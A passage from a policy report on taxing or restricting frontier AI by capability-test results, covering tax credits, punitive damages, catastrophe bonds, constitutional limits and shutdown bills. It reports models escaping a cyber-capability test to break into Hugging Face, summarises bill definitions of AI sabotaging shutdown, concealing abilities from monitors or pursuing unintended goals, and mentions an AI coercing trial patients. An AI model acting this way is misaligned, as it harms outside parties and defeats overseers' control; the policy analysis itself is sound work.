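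A government could also reduce the taxes of developers that work on safety. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI safety and security. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (except where publication would be a security risk) and keep a public responsible scaling policy (another name for a frontier safety policy). The memo recommends that the credit expire after ten years so that Congress would have to review it.

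This credit depends on how much a developer spends and what it publishes. Two companies with the same qualifying research budget would get the same credit even if one had made its model much safer and the other had achieved nothing. The credit might also be worth little to the companies it is meant for, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax (Ramzanali, 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). A credit against that tax would give them nothing for now unless the government paid it out in cash or let them save it for later years, and ARI doesn't specify either.

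*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) proposes combining rewards with penalties. Companies would get tax credits for safety research, and consumers would get them for buying safe AI products. Companies that broke the rules would face rising tax penalties, and the revenue would pay for public safety research. The consumer credit is the part most likely to depend on tests. Arbel models it on tax incentives for energy-efficient products and would limit it to AI products certified as safe and reliable. Certification would require testing, but the qualities given as examples include protecting personal data and reducing bias, which have little to do with whether a model can help make a weapon.

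Any credit for safety work also gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Arbel proposes requiring detailed documentation, using industry benchmarks, and relying on the tax authority's experience in judging claims for research credits.

### Damages and bonds

Courts could serve some of the purpose of a tax. In principle, the threat of a lawsuit already makes a developer consider the harm it might cause, but this fails for the largest disasters. A company worth $10 billion can't pay $100 billion in damages, so lawsuits give it no more reason to prevent a $100 billion loss than a $10 billion one. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for such disasters in advance. When an AI system caused a smaller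 harm of a related kind, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. If training and deploying the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe punitive damages equal to a millionth of the value of preventing extinction, divided among the related cases. Each plaintiff's share would be:

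S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total loss for which the developer could expect to pay ordinary compensation. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much the risk of disaster falls when the developer takes precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average for all kinds of injury. For example, if N were $10 million and the plaintiff had suffered 5% of the total loss, the basic award would be $500,000. If precautions against that injury reduced the risk of disaster twice as much as the average precaution, the award would double to $1 million.

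Tests would help the court to estimate N. For each route to catastrophe, testers would use one set of tests to estimate the probability that the system could follow it, and another to estimate the probability that it would if it could. N would therefore be much smaller for a capable model that behaved well than for one that behaved badly. Weil treats the total across routes as a lower bound, because testers won't have thought of every route.

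The weakness is that developers pay only after somebody is hurt. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability deals poorly with large risks that are unlikely to give any warning first. A discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* raises the related problem that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones. Weil agrees that this could happen and therefore wants the formula to give heavy weight to how closely each injury is connected to the larger risk. Trout is more critical and expects courts' estimates to vary so widely that a company might consider hiring good lawyers a safer investment than funding good safety research.

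Weil's framework would also require developers to carry liability insurance before any accident happens, with more coverage for more dangerous models, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026). But ordinary insurers may not want to sell this insurance. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers will almost certainly exclude catastrophic AI risks if the law lets them.

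Catastrophe bonds would raise the money from investors instead. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version in which investors put money into a fund and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined type of disaster occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Each developer's payments would include a surcharge set by a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating based partly on safety tests and audits. The surcharge makes these bonds closer to a test-linked tax than most actual tax proposals are.

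The proposal estimates that investors would lose an average of 2% of the fund a year and would want a return of 10% to 14% because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. The bonds would therefore cover at most half a percent of the damage from the $100 billion disaster in the earlier example. The payments also go to investors and are voluntary unless a regulator requires them, for instance as a condition of a licence.

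The index would need results that private testers can't easily obtain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that no private evaluator can run some tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, though the results would directly help insurers set prices. If so, even a market-based scheme would depend on government testing.

### The taxes legislators are considering

No known tax, enacted or introduced, has an amount that depends on a capability test. Ramzanali's list of 34 AI taxes includes enacted laws, proposals and options governments could adopt, and it describes none of them that way, though it may not include every state bill. Most of the taxes now in political debate are meant to address job losses, public revenue or the cost of electricity.

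The bill closest in form to a test-linked tax is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in the House in 2026. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains that large AI companies would pay the larger of two taxes, a token tax on the amount of text or other output their models process or a tax on AI revenue. The rates would start at 2% of the value of the tokens and 3% of revenue, and would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The bill already links an AI tax to a measurement that companies don't control. A test-linked tax could work similarly, with a danger score in place of the unemployment rate, but the government has published unemployment figures for decades and has no comparable measure of danger.

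Supporters of token taxes generally say that the taxes aren't meant to target danger. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend research on a token tax as a remedy for AI's economic risks, which they contrast with the risks from its capabilities. A token tax would raise far more from a harmless model that millions of people use every day than from a dangerous one that a few criminals use rarely. Tokens are also an awkward unit to tax, because each company divides text in its own way. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, warn that Congress would be taxing a measurement that the companies control.

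Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would instead impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own stock. The stock would go into a public fund, which Wamhoff and colleagues report could start at around $7 trillion and pay every American about $1,000 in the first year. Supporters also want the public to have a say in the companies' decisions, and that might affect safety. But the tax would not depend on how dangerous a company's models are.

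Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to charge large data centers a fee on the electricity they use, and Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Electricity is easy to measure, and a tax on it closely matches the strain on the grid. But the tax poorly reflects how dangerous a model is, because a model uses about the same electricity to write a poem as to write equally long instructions for an attack.

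Choi and Connell (2026) argue in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* that any fixed tax policy is too fragile when nobody knows whether AI will replace workers or help them. Forecasts of how dangerous models will become are at least as uncertain, so the same reasoning supports a tax that changes with the evidence of danger, if that evidence is good enough.

### Whether developers would pay and carry on

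Faivre and Cen note that AI taxes in general are practical because governments already know how to assess and audit taxes, and even small companies know how to pay them. A tax can also provide steady funding for oversight, which otherwise depends on yearly decisions by Congress. In the US Senate, tax bills can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A divided Senate might therefore pass a tax on AI developers when it couldn't pass a licensing law.

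A test-linked tax would lose some of these advantages. Tax inspectors can check a company's revenue or electricity bills, but they have no experience checking whether a virology test was fair. Faivre and Cen also like taxes because taxes can avoid disputes over technical definitions, but a tax based on a danger score would bring those disputes back. Rules about how to run the tests might not qualify for the simple-majority procedure for budget matters. Companies could also try to avoid the tax or move abroad, and the Constitution may limit what Congress can do.

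The most common objection to a corrective tax is that companies will pay it and carry on. Suppose the model in the first example earns $5 billion a year. Its developer will release it whether the tax is $10 million or $100 million, since even the larger amount is only 2% of earnings. The tax would take all the earnings only if the estimated chance of disaster reached 1 in 20 a year. The House bill's 3% tax on revenue, which doesn't depend on danger, would cost the same developer $150 million.

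An economist could reply that this is the right result. A product worth $5 billion a year that causes an expected $100 million of harm benefits society on balance, and the tax still gives its developer reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on safeguards. Faivre and Cen accept the objection as a real limit but also see a strength in it, because an outright ban may be too strong. They consider the objection most serious where money can't undo the harm, and give unsafe AI development as one example.

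The economist's reply also depends heavily on the estimates. If the possible disaster were a pandemic costing $10 trillion, a 1-in-10,000 chance would mean a tax of $1 billion, and the developer would still release the model. A 1-in-1,000 chance would mean a tax of $10 billion, twice what the model earns, and the developer would withdraw it. Current tests can't rule out a tenfold error like this. In the $100 billion case, such an error would change the tax but not the decision to release, while in the pandemic case it would also change whether the public gets the model.

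The tax would also be a heavier burden on developers that earn less. A university that published an open-weight model with the same danger score would owe the same $10 million as the company earning $5 billion. The company would barely notice the tax, but the university would probably have to abandon its model.

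## Practical and legal obstacles to a tax based on test results

During 2026, American politicians and business people argued over whether to tax AI tokens. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed charging a fraction of a cent per token. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo preferred a 10% surcharge on token charges. Both wanted the money to go to workers rather than safety, but most of the practical objections collected in The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) also apply to a test-linked tax. The legal obstacles are harder to judge because no court has ruled on such a tax, so we can only infer how existing cases would apply.

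### Turning a score into a tax bill

Discussing tokens in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that a tax faces problems if nobody can identify its base, or what it taxes. AI companies already count tokens to bill customers, but nobody keeps a similar count of danger, and there is no agreed way to convert a virology score into dollars. Faivre and Cen note that it is hard to forecast which abilities people will exploit for cyberattacks, or who will exploit them.

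Faivre and Cen suggest a uniform rate as a second-best approximation when the cost of a harm is unknown or varies. Congress could similarly set a few tax bands in law, such as $10 million a year for a model that helps novices make known weapons and $100 million for one that helps experts make new ones. This would be practical to administer, since officials would only have to choose a band and developers would know the possible charges in advance. But the amounts would be political choices rather than measurements of harm, and a developer whose model fell in the middle of a band would save nothing by making it slightly safer.

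Secrecy is another problem. Taxpayers can normally see and dispute the evidence behind a tax bill, but the results of a weapons test may be classified, and model details are trade secrets. In the nearest proposal, Irwin and colleagues would audit token taxes in stages. Auditors would first check a company's usage from outside. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount based on typical usage, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxes. They would demand full access to the company's systems only as a last resort.

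A test-linked tax could copy the standard charge. A developer would owe a fixed amount for a model of a given size unless it agreed to full government testing. That would probably deal with the problem of trade secrets, because the developer could pay the charge instead of disclosing them. If the results were classified, the government would also need judges and security-cleared lawyers who could examine the tests in private. Even then, the size of the tax could reveal the result. If the rate were $1 million per point, a listed company that reported a $71 million tax bill to its shareholders would reveal a score of 71. Charging the same amount for a range of scores would reveal less.

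### Falling prices and customers who pay

The economist David Friedman objected to a fixed tax per token because token prices had fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. If a million tokens cost $10 and the tax on them were $1, another 200-fold fall would cut their price to 5 cents, and the tax would be 20 times the price. The AI Daily Brief reports that token prices have recently been rising, so a fixed tax could also become too small.

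A percentage tax, like Weinberg's, solves this problem for a government that wants revenue. It is less suitable for correcting a harm, because the tax on each token falls when tokens become cheaper, even though the model is no less dangerous. The model may even do more damage, since more people can afford to use it. A fixed yearly charge per model would avoid the problem, because it doesn't depend on the price or number of tokens.

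Another criticism is that consumers would ultimately pay a new AI tax, as Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, another think tank, told Bloomberg. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, recommend taxing AI services sold to final consumers and exempting business use, so that the tax doesn't build up at each stage of production. Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, proposed roughly the opposite, a tax on large-scale corporate use that would spare consumers. Neither exemption makes sense for a tax based on how dangerous a model is, because an attacker could use a consumer or a business account.

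Another advantage of a fixed yearly charge is that a developer already setting the most profitable price would have little reason to pass it on to customers, since raising prices would not reduce the charge. The drawback is that the charge would not discourage customers from using a dangerous model. It would affect only the developer's decisions about whether to offer the model and how safe to make it.

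### Small firms and untaxed models

Irwin and colleagues would exempt companies below a revenue threshold to protect small businesses. If a developer owed nothing on revenue up to $100 million and a flat $10 million above that, a company earning $101 million would do better to turn away $2 million of business. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may also restructure to stay below a threshold.

Legislators have well-tested remedies for both problems. They could phase the tax in, for instance by charging 10% of revenue above $100 million until the bill reaches $10 million. The company earning $101 million would then owe $100,000. Legislators could also count companies under common ownership as one. But a small company can build a dangerous model, and no adjustment to a revenue threshold fixes that. A corrective tax should exempt developers whose models are harmless, whatever their size.

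Friedman's strongest objection is that a tax on American providers works like a subsidy for foreign ones, because customers can send their requests abroad. Irwin and colleagues would therefore tax AI where the customer is rather than where the model runs. This is practical for hosted models because many governments already make foreign sellers of digital services collect consumption taxes, and a company that wants to keep large corporate customers has good reason to comply.

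A tax collected at the point of sale does not work for someone who runs an open-weight model privately, since there is no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced AI chips and ways to monitor them, but nobody has yet shown that this is feasible. This gap matters more for a test-linked tax than for a token tax. If customers switch to an untaxed open-weight model, a token tax loses revenue, while a test-linked tax may make the public less safe because users can remove the model's safeguards.

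### When a tax is really a penalty

The US Constitution gives Congress broad power to tax, including to influence behavior. But the Supreme Court has sometimes ruled that a charge Congress called a tax was really a penalty. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), it struck down a federal tax on companies that employed children for this reason. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), it upheld as a tax the payment that the Affordable Care Act required from people without health insurance, even though Congress had called it a penalty. The table compares the features that mattered most in these cases with those of a tax based on test results.

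| Feature | Child labor tax: a penalty | Health insurance payment: a tax | Test-linked tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A tenth of the year's profit, even for one child employed for one day | No more than the price of insurance | Depends on the estimate of harm |
| Knowledge | Only employers who knew the child's age owed it | Irrelevant | Irrelevant, if the charge depends only on the score |
| Enforcement | Tax and labor officials | Tax officials | Probably tax officials and CAISI |

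The 2012 decision also relied on the fact that people who paid had broken no law. A test-linked tax should easily meet that condition, but its size is a greater risk. A $10 million charge on a model that earns $5 billion a year would leave the developer a real choice, while a $10 billion charge on the same model would look like a ban. An extra charge for hiding test results would be a penalty, whatever it was called.

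If a court decided that the charge was a penalty rather than a tax, the government would lose less than it did in 1922. The Court then held that Congress had no power to regulate child labor in factories, so the tax on employers of children failed once the justices saw it as regulation. Congress can now regulate products sold across state lines, and could probably impose an outright penalty on developers. But the label would still affect how a company could challenge the charge. Taxpayers generally have to pay first and sue for a refund later, whereas a company facing a civil penalty can often go to court before paying and may be entitled to a jury.

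### Who may set the rate

A president who wanted to charge developers without a new law would have a weak case. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled against tariffs President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents "regulate" imports during an emergency. Six of the nine justices agreed that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. The government had conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. Three of the six added that Congress would have to clearly authorize such a far-reaching power.

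The ruling concerned tariffs, but its reasoning seems to apply to AI too. If Congress gave CAISI the power to regulate frontier models and did not mention taxes, CAISI probably could not charge developers according to their models' scores. The 1977 law does let presidents block or prohibit certain transactions involving foreign interests, so a president might find it easier to forbid the use of a model than to tax it.

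Congress could authorize the tax explicitly and let an agency set the amounts. The most useful precedent is the Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone service for rural and poor customers, among others. Telephone companies must pay a share of their revenue into the fund. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) recalculates that share every quarter, and it reached 25.2% in early 2022. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the law required the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount for defined services, which meant it could collect neither more nor less than those services needed.

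An older case, *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), is closer to a test-linked tax. The Court let the president adjust import duties to match the measured difference between production costs at home and abroad. A law that tied a tax rate to measured danger would work similarly. But officials can find production costs in company accounts, while estimates of expected harm can differ tenfold. An instruction to charge "whatever reflects the danger" might not limit the agency enough, so writing tax bands into the statute would be safer.

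The telephone case also suggests how to handle tests that stop being useful. The law let the FCC change which services it subsidized as technology advanced, as long as they still met criteria set by Congress. Congress could likewise define the abilities that matter and let CAISI replace the tests. Private evaluators such as METR could run those tests, since the Court allowed a private company to prepare the FCC's figures, but CAISI would have to make the final decision.

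This part of the law could change. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, dissented in the telephone case. According to SCOTUSblog, he argued that legislators must set a tax's rate themselves and that the existing law was closer to a "blank check". If a majority of the Court adopted that view, Congress would have to write the whole schedule of charges into the statute.

### Exports, shares and speakers

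The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. In 1996 it struck down a federal tax on insurance for goods being shipped abroad. The clause covers "articles" exported from a state, and it is an open question whether an answer sent from an American data center to a customer in France counts as one. A yearly charge on every dangerous model, wherever its customers live, would probably be constitutional, because the Court has long allowed general taxes on goods that might later be exported. A charge for each use by a foreign customer is more likely to be struck down. Exempting foreign use would avoid the legal problem, but the tax would then miss use by attackers abroad.

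A second limit affects taxes that companies pay in shares, such as the Sanders bill's 50% charge. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, except an income tax, among the states by population. Wyoming has about 0.17% of the US population, so its taxpayers would owe about $1.7 million of every $1 billion raised, even if the state had no AI developer. That would make a direct tax on AI companies unworkable. Wamhoff and colleagues describe the Sanders charge as an excise, which is a tax on an activity and doesn't have to be divided this way. But they note that Congress has never used a tax to take part ownership of a company.

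In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on Americans who owned shares in certain foreign companies, because those companies had earned income that Congress could attribute to their owners. The majority expressly avoided ruling on taxes on wealth or on rising share prices, so opponents of the Sanders bill could still argue that taking half of a company's stock is a tax on property, whatever Congress calls it. A cash charge for releasing a dangerous model looks much more like an ordinary excise.

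The third limit protects speakers. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Because the first $100,000 worth was exempt, only a few large publishers paid the tax, and one of them paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court found no sign that legislators wanted to punish anyone, but it considered a special tax on a small part of the press too easy to abuse.

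If courts treat a model's answers as protected speech, a tax on five or six frontier developers would resemble the Minnesota tax. The government could argue that it is taxing a dangerous ability rather than an opinion. That argument is stronger when the ability is breaking into computers than when it is explaining virology. A tax based on test results would be easier to defend if it covered every model with the measured ability. Exempting small companies is the usual way to make a tax less burdensome, but here it would make the tax look more like one on a few selected speakers.

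### What a simple majority can pass

Congress could pass an AI tax through budget reconciliation, but the Byrd Rule limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its policy purpose. The Senate then needs 60 votes to keep the provision.

In 2025, Republican senators tried to use reconciliation to remove gun silencers from a law that taxes certain weapons and requires owners to register them. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, said the change broke the Byrd Rule. Congress instead cut the $200 tax on silencers to zero and left the registration requirement in place. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably use reconciliation to set the amount of an AI tax, but not to create a separate duty to test models or to give CAISI access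 to them.

Legislators might get around this by giving a tax credit to developers whose models pass a government test. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which also passed through reconciliation, similarly gave larger clean-energy credits to companies that met rules on wages and apprenticeships. The tax would still have to be expected to raise money. If it were so high that every developer would withdraw its model, opponents could say the revenue was incidental to a ban.

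### State taxes

States face further limits. *Ad Infinitum* (Megally, Wingfield and Enriquez, 2026) describes why the Maryland Tax Court rejected the country's first tax on digital advertising in August 2026. Maryland taxed online advertising but not similar advertising in print or on television, which violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law against discriminatory taxes on internet commerce. The rate rose from 2.5% to 10% with a company's worldwide revenue, so Maryland was in effect taxing business done elsewhere. The law also exempted "news" without defining it. Maryland is likely to appeal, and ITEP, in *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age*, was more hopeful that courts would uphold most such taxes.

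A state tax on dangerous models could probably avoid the first problem. The Multistate Tax Commission's draft *White Paper Section on Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2026) explains that the federal law applies only if a similar product reaches customers without the internet and gets better tax treatment. A court in Arizona allowed a tax on automated payroll software, even though the same work was exempt when employees did it by hand, because the difference did not depend on the internet. A state could therefore tax AI models without taxing human experts, as long as it also taxed models that customers run offline.

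The worldwide scale of the danger is a harder problem. If a model's expected harm is $10 million a year and 2% of its use is in Maryland, the state could reasonably charge for $200,000 of that harm, not all of it. Each state's tax would be too small to change a developer's decisions unless many states acted together. An exemption for developers with low worldwide revenue would raise the same objection as Maryland's $100 million threshold, which the court found unfair to large out-of-state companies.

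Some states may rule out such taxes. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has published *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, which would prohibit taxes that single out AI, including taxes on computing power.

### The European Union and American retaliation

In the European Union, a tax law generally needs the agreement of all 27 national governments, so any one of them can block it. The European Commission's 2018 proposal for a 3% tax on large digital companies failed after a few countries, including Ireland, opposed it. The EU passed its AI Act by majority vote because the act regulates a market and does not raise taxes.

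The EU has sometimes charged companies in ways other than taxes. It could not agree on a carbon tax in the 1990s, but later created a market in emission permits by majority vote. A permit market would work badly for frontier models, because so few companies would take part. A supervisory fee, like the one the EU already charges large online platforms, is more realistic, but it would only cover the cost of testing. Member countries can also tax AI companies on their own, as France and others do with digital services.

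Those countries risk American retaliation. On June 26, 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, effective immediately and regardless of existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). Most of the companies a test-linked tax would charge are American, so Trump might respond to it in the same way, even though it is not a digital services tax.

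The *Learning Resources* decision makes the threat harder to carry out, because Trump can no longer use the 1977 emergency law for tariffs. Of the other tariff laws that Chief Justice John Roberts listed, one limits the rate to 15% for 150 days and two limit it to 50%. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the usual basis for action against digital taxes, requires an investigation and consultation with the targeted country. A 100% tariff is therefore possible but would be difficult to impose quickly.

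On November 25 the US government used Section 301 to propose tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU. The proposed rates for several of them are 18% to 35%, and the proposal sets no starting date (EconoTimes, *USTR Proposes Tariffs on 14 Economies as Markets Slide*, 2026). It concerns excess industrial capacity, not digital taxes, so it does not carry out the June threat.

Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries tax AI together, because the United States would find it harder to punish a large market than a single small country. The EU is the obvious group, but its unanimity rule would let the government most afraid of tariffs veto the tax. A smaller coalition of willing countries could go ahead without that government, but it would have less bargaining power.

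## Who could order a model shut down, and on what findings

A developer can keep a taxed model on the market, but not one that officials have ordered shut down. European Union law already lets officials remove a general-purpose model from the EU market because of the danger it poses. The United States has no such law, although in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control law to force two Claude models offline. Members of Congress, California's governor and Anthropic have since proposed clearer powers.

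The proposals differ most in what officials would have to find before they acted. Some would allow a shutdown order if a test result indicated a serious and immediate danger. Another would require officials to wait until a model had misbehaved outside a test.

### Powers already in force

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can test a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is following the rules, or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt such a test. Under Article 93, the Commission can require safeguards if the test raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Unlike a withdrawal, a recall also covers copies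 that customers already have.

A test result can be enough for the Commission to act before any accident, if the measure is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and accept promises that then become legally binding. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond, but the Commission can act sooner in urgent cases. A provider that ignores the measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $150 million.

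These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force a few days earlier. It postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the act.

American states rely on reports and fines instead. California's *SB 53* requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties for violations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to report safety incidents, with a deadline of 72 hours. Neither law lets officials remove a model because it did badly on a test. A developer could publish an alarming result, follow its own safety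 framework and keep selling the model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models because of how they obtained the data used to build them. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models that it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms it had built with data collected from children without their parents' permission. These settlements are a precedent for destroying a working model, but a capability test would not have revealed how the companies obtained the data.

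### The first American bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to shut them down completely (a "kill switch"). It would also have forbidden them to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a developer that broke these rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. Two years later, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

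The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require Department of Energy testing for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and scheming. Developers could not release a model without meeting the testing program's requirements, and according to the security company ObjectSecurity, violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

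Under the Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act, a developer would have to take part in the evaluation program and hand over what the department asked for, but a bad result would not block a model's release. The department would use the results to write a plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend standards and licences. MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, partly because the options the bill considers go as far as nationalization. Congress would therefore have evidence before it decided what should happen to a dangerous model, but officials would have no new power to stop one in the meantime.

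The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release but give it no power to block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so how well the requirement worked would depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

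### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one it had not yet released, could attack computer systems. The test prompted them to pursue what the company called "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the attacker. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised stronger protections around training and testing.

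The break-in is hard to classify under a law based on test results, because it happened during a capability test but did real damage to an outside company.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, order them to do so. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might cover certain accounts or the whole system.

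The secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shut-down mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

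Three of these require no deaths or damage, but all of them must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so a test result alone would never be enough. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. For example, OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity would not have allowed a shutdown order, however dangerous officials thought the model was.

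Some of the bill's supporters describe it more broadly. Brad Carson, president of ARI, said it would empower the government to act when a system in use "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the secretary's emergency power requires an incident. The phrase "credible risk" appears in a passage of the bill about the gradual measures that developers might have to be able to take.

Because the bill exempts testing, it may not even cover the Hugging Face break-in. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to that incident. The break-in doesn't seem to fit the exemption for red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a "controlled environment", because Hugging Face's computers were not part of one. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI said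 the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". A company could argue that everything the models did was part of the evaluation and therefore exempt.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers the unreleased model, because it applies to companies that make the technology in question available to others. CISA could issue rules changing which companies and systems the law covers, but the bill gives it no similar power to redefine an incident. A court could plausibly rule either way. Congress could settle the matter by exempting only what a model does inside the test environment and stating that the law covers unreleased models.

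Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to June's problem with the Claude models, in which researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards. That claim is harder to accept because the bill's list of covered incidents does not include weak safeguards. Under the bill, the government could not have acted until one of the models did something on the list.

A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to maintain a shut-down mechanism.

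The bill, H.R. 9917, was in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu has urged Congress to pass it this year and acknowledges that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", without waiting for an incident. The power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could have applied to the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face.

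A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Help that people could easily find elsewhere does not count. "Imminent" means that the risk is present or impending.

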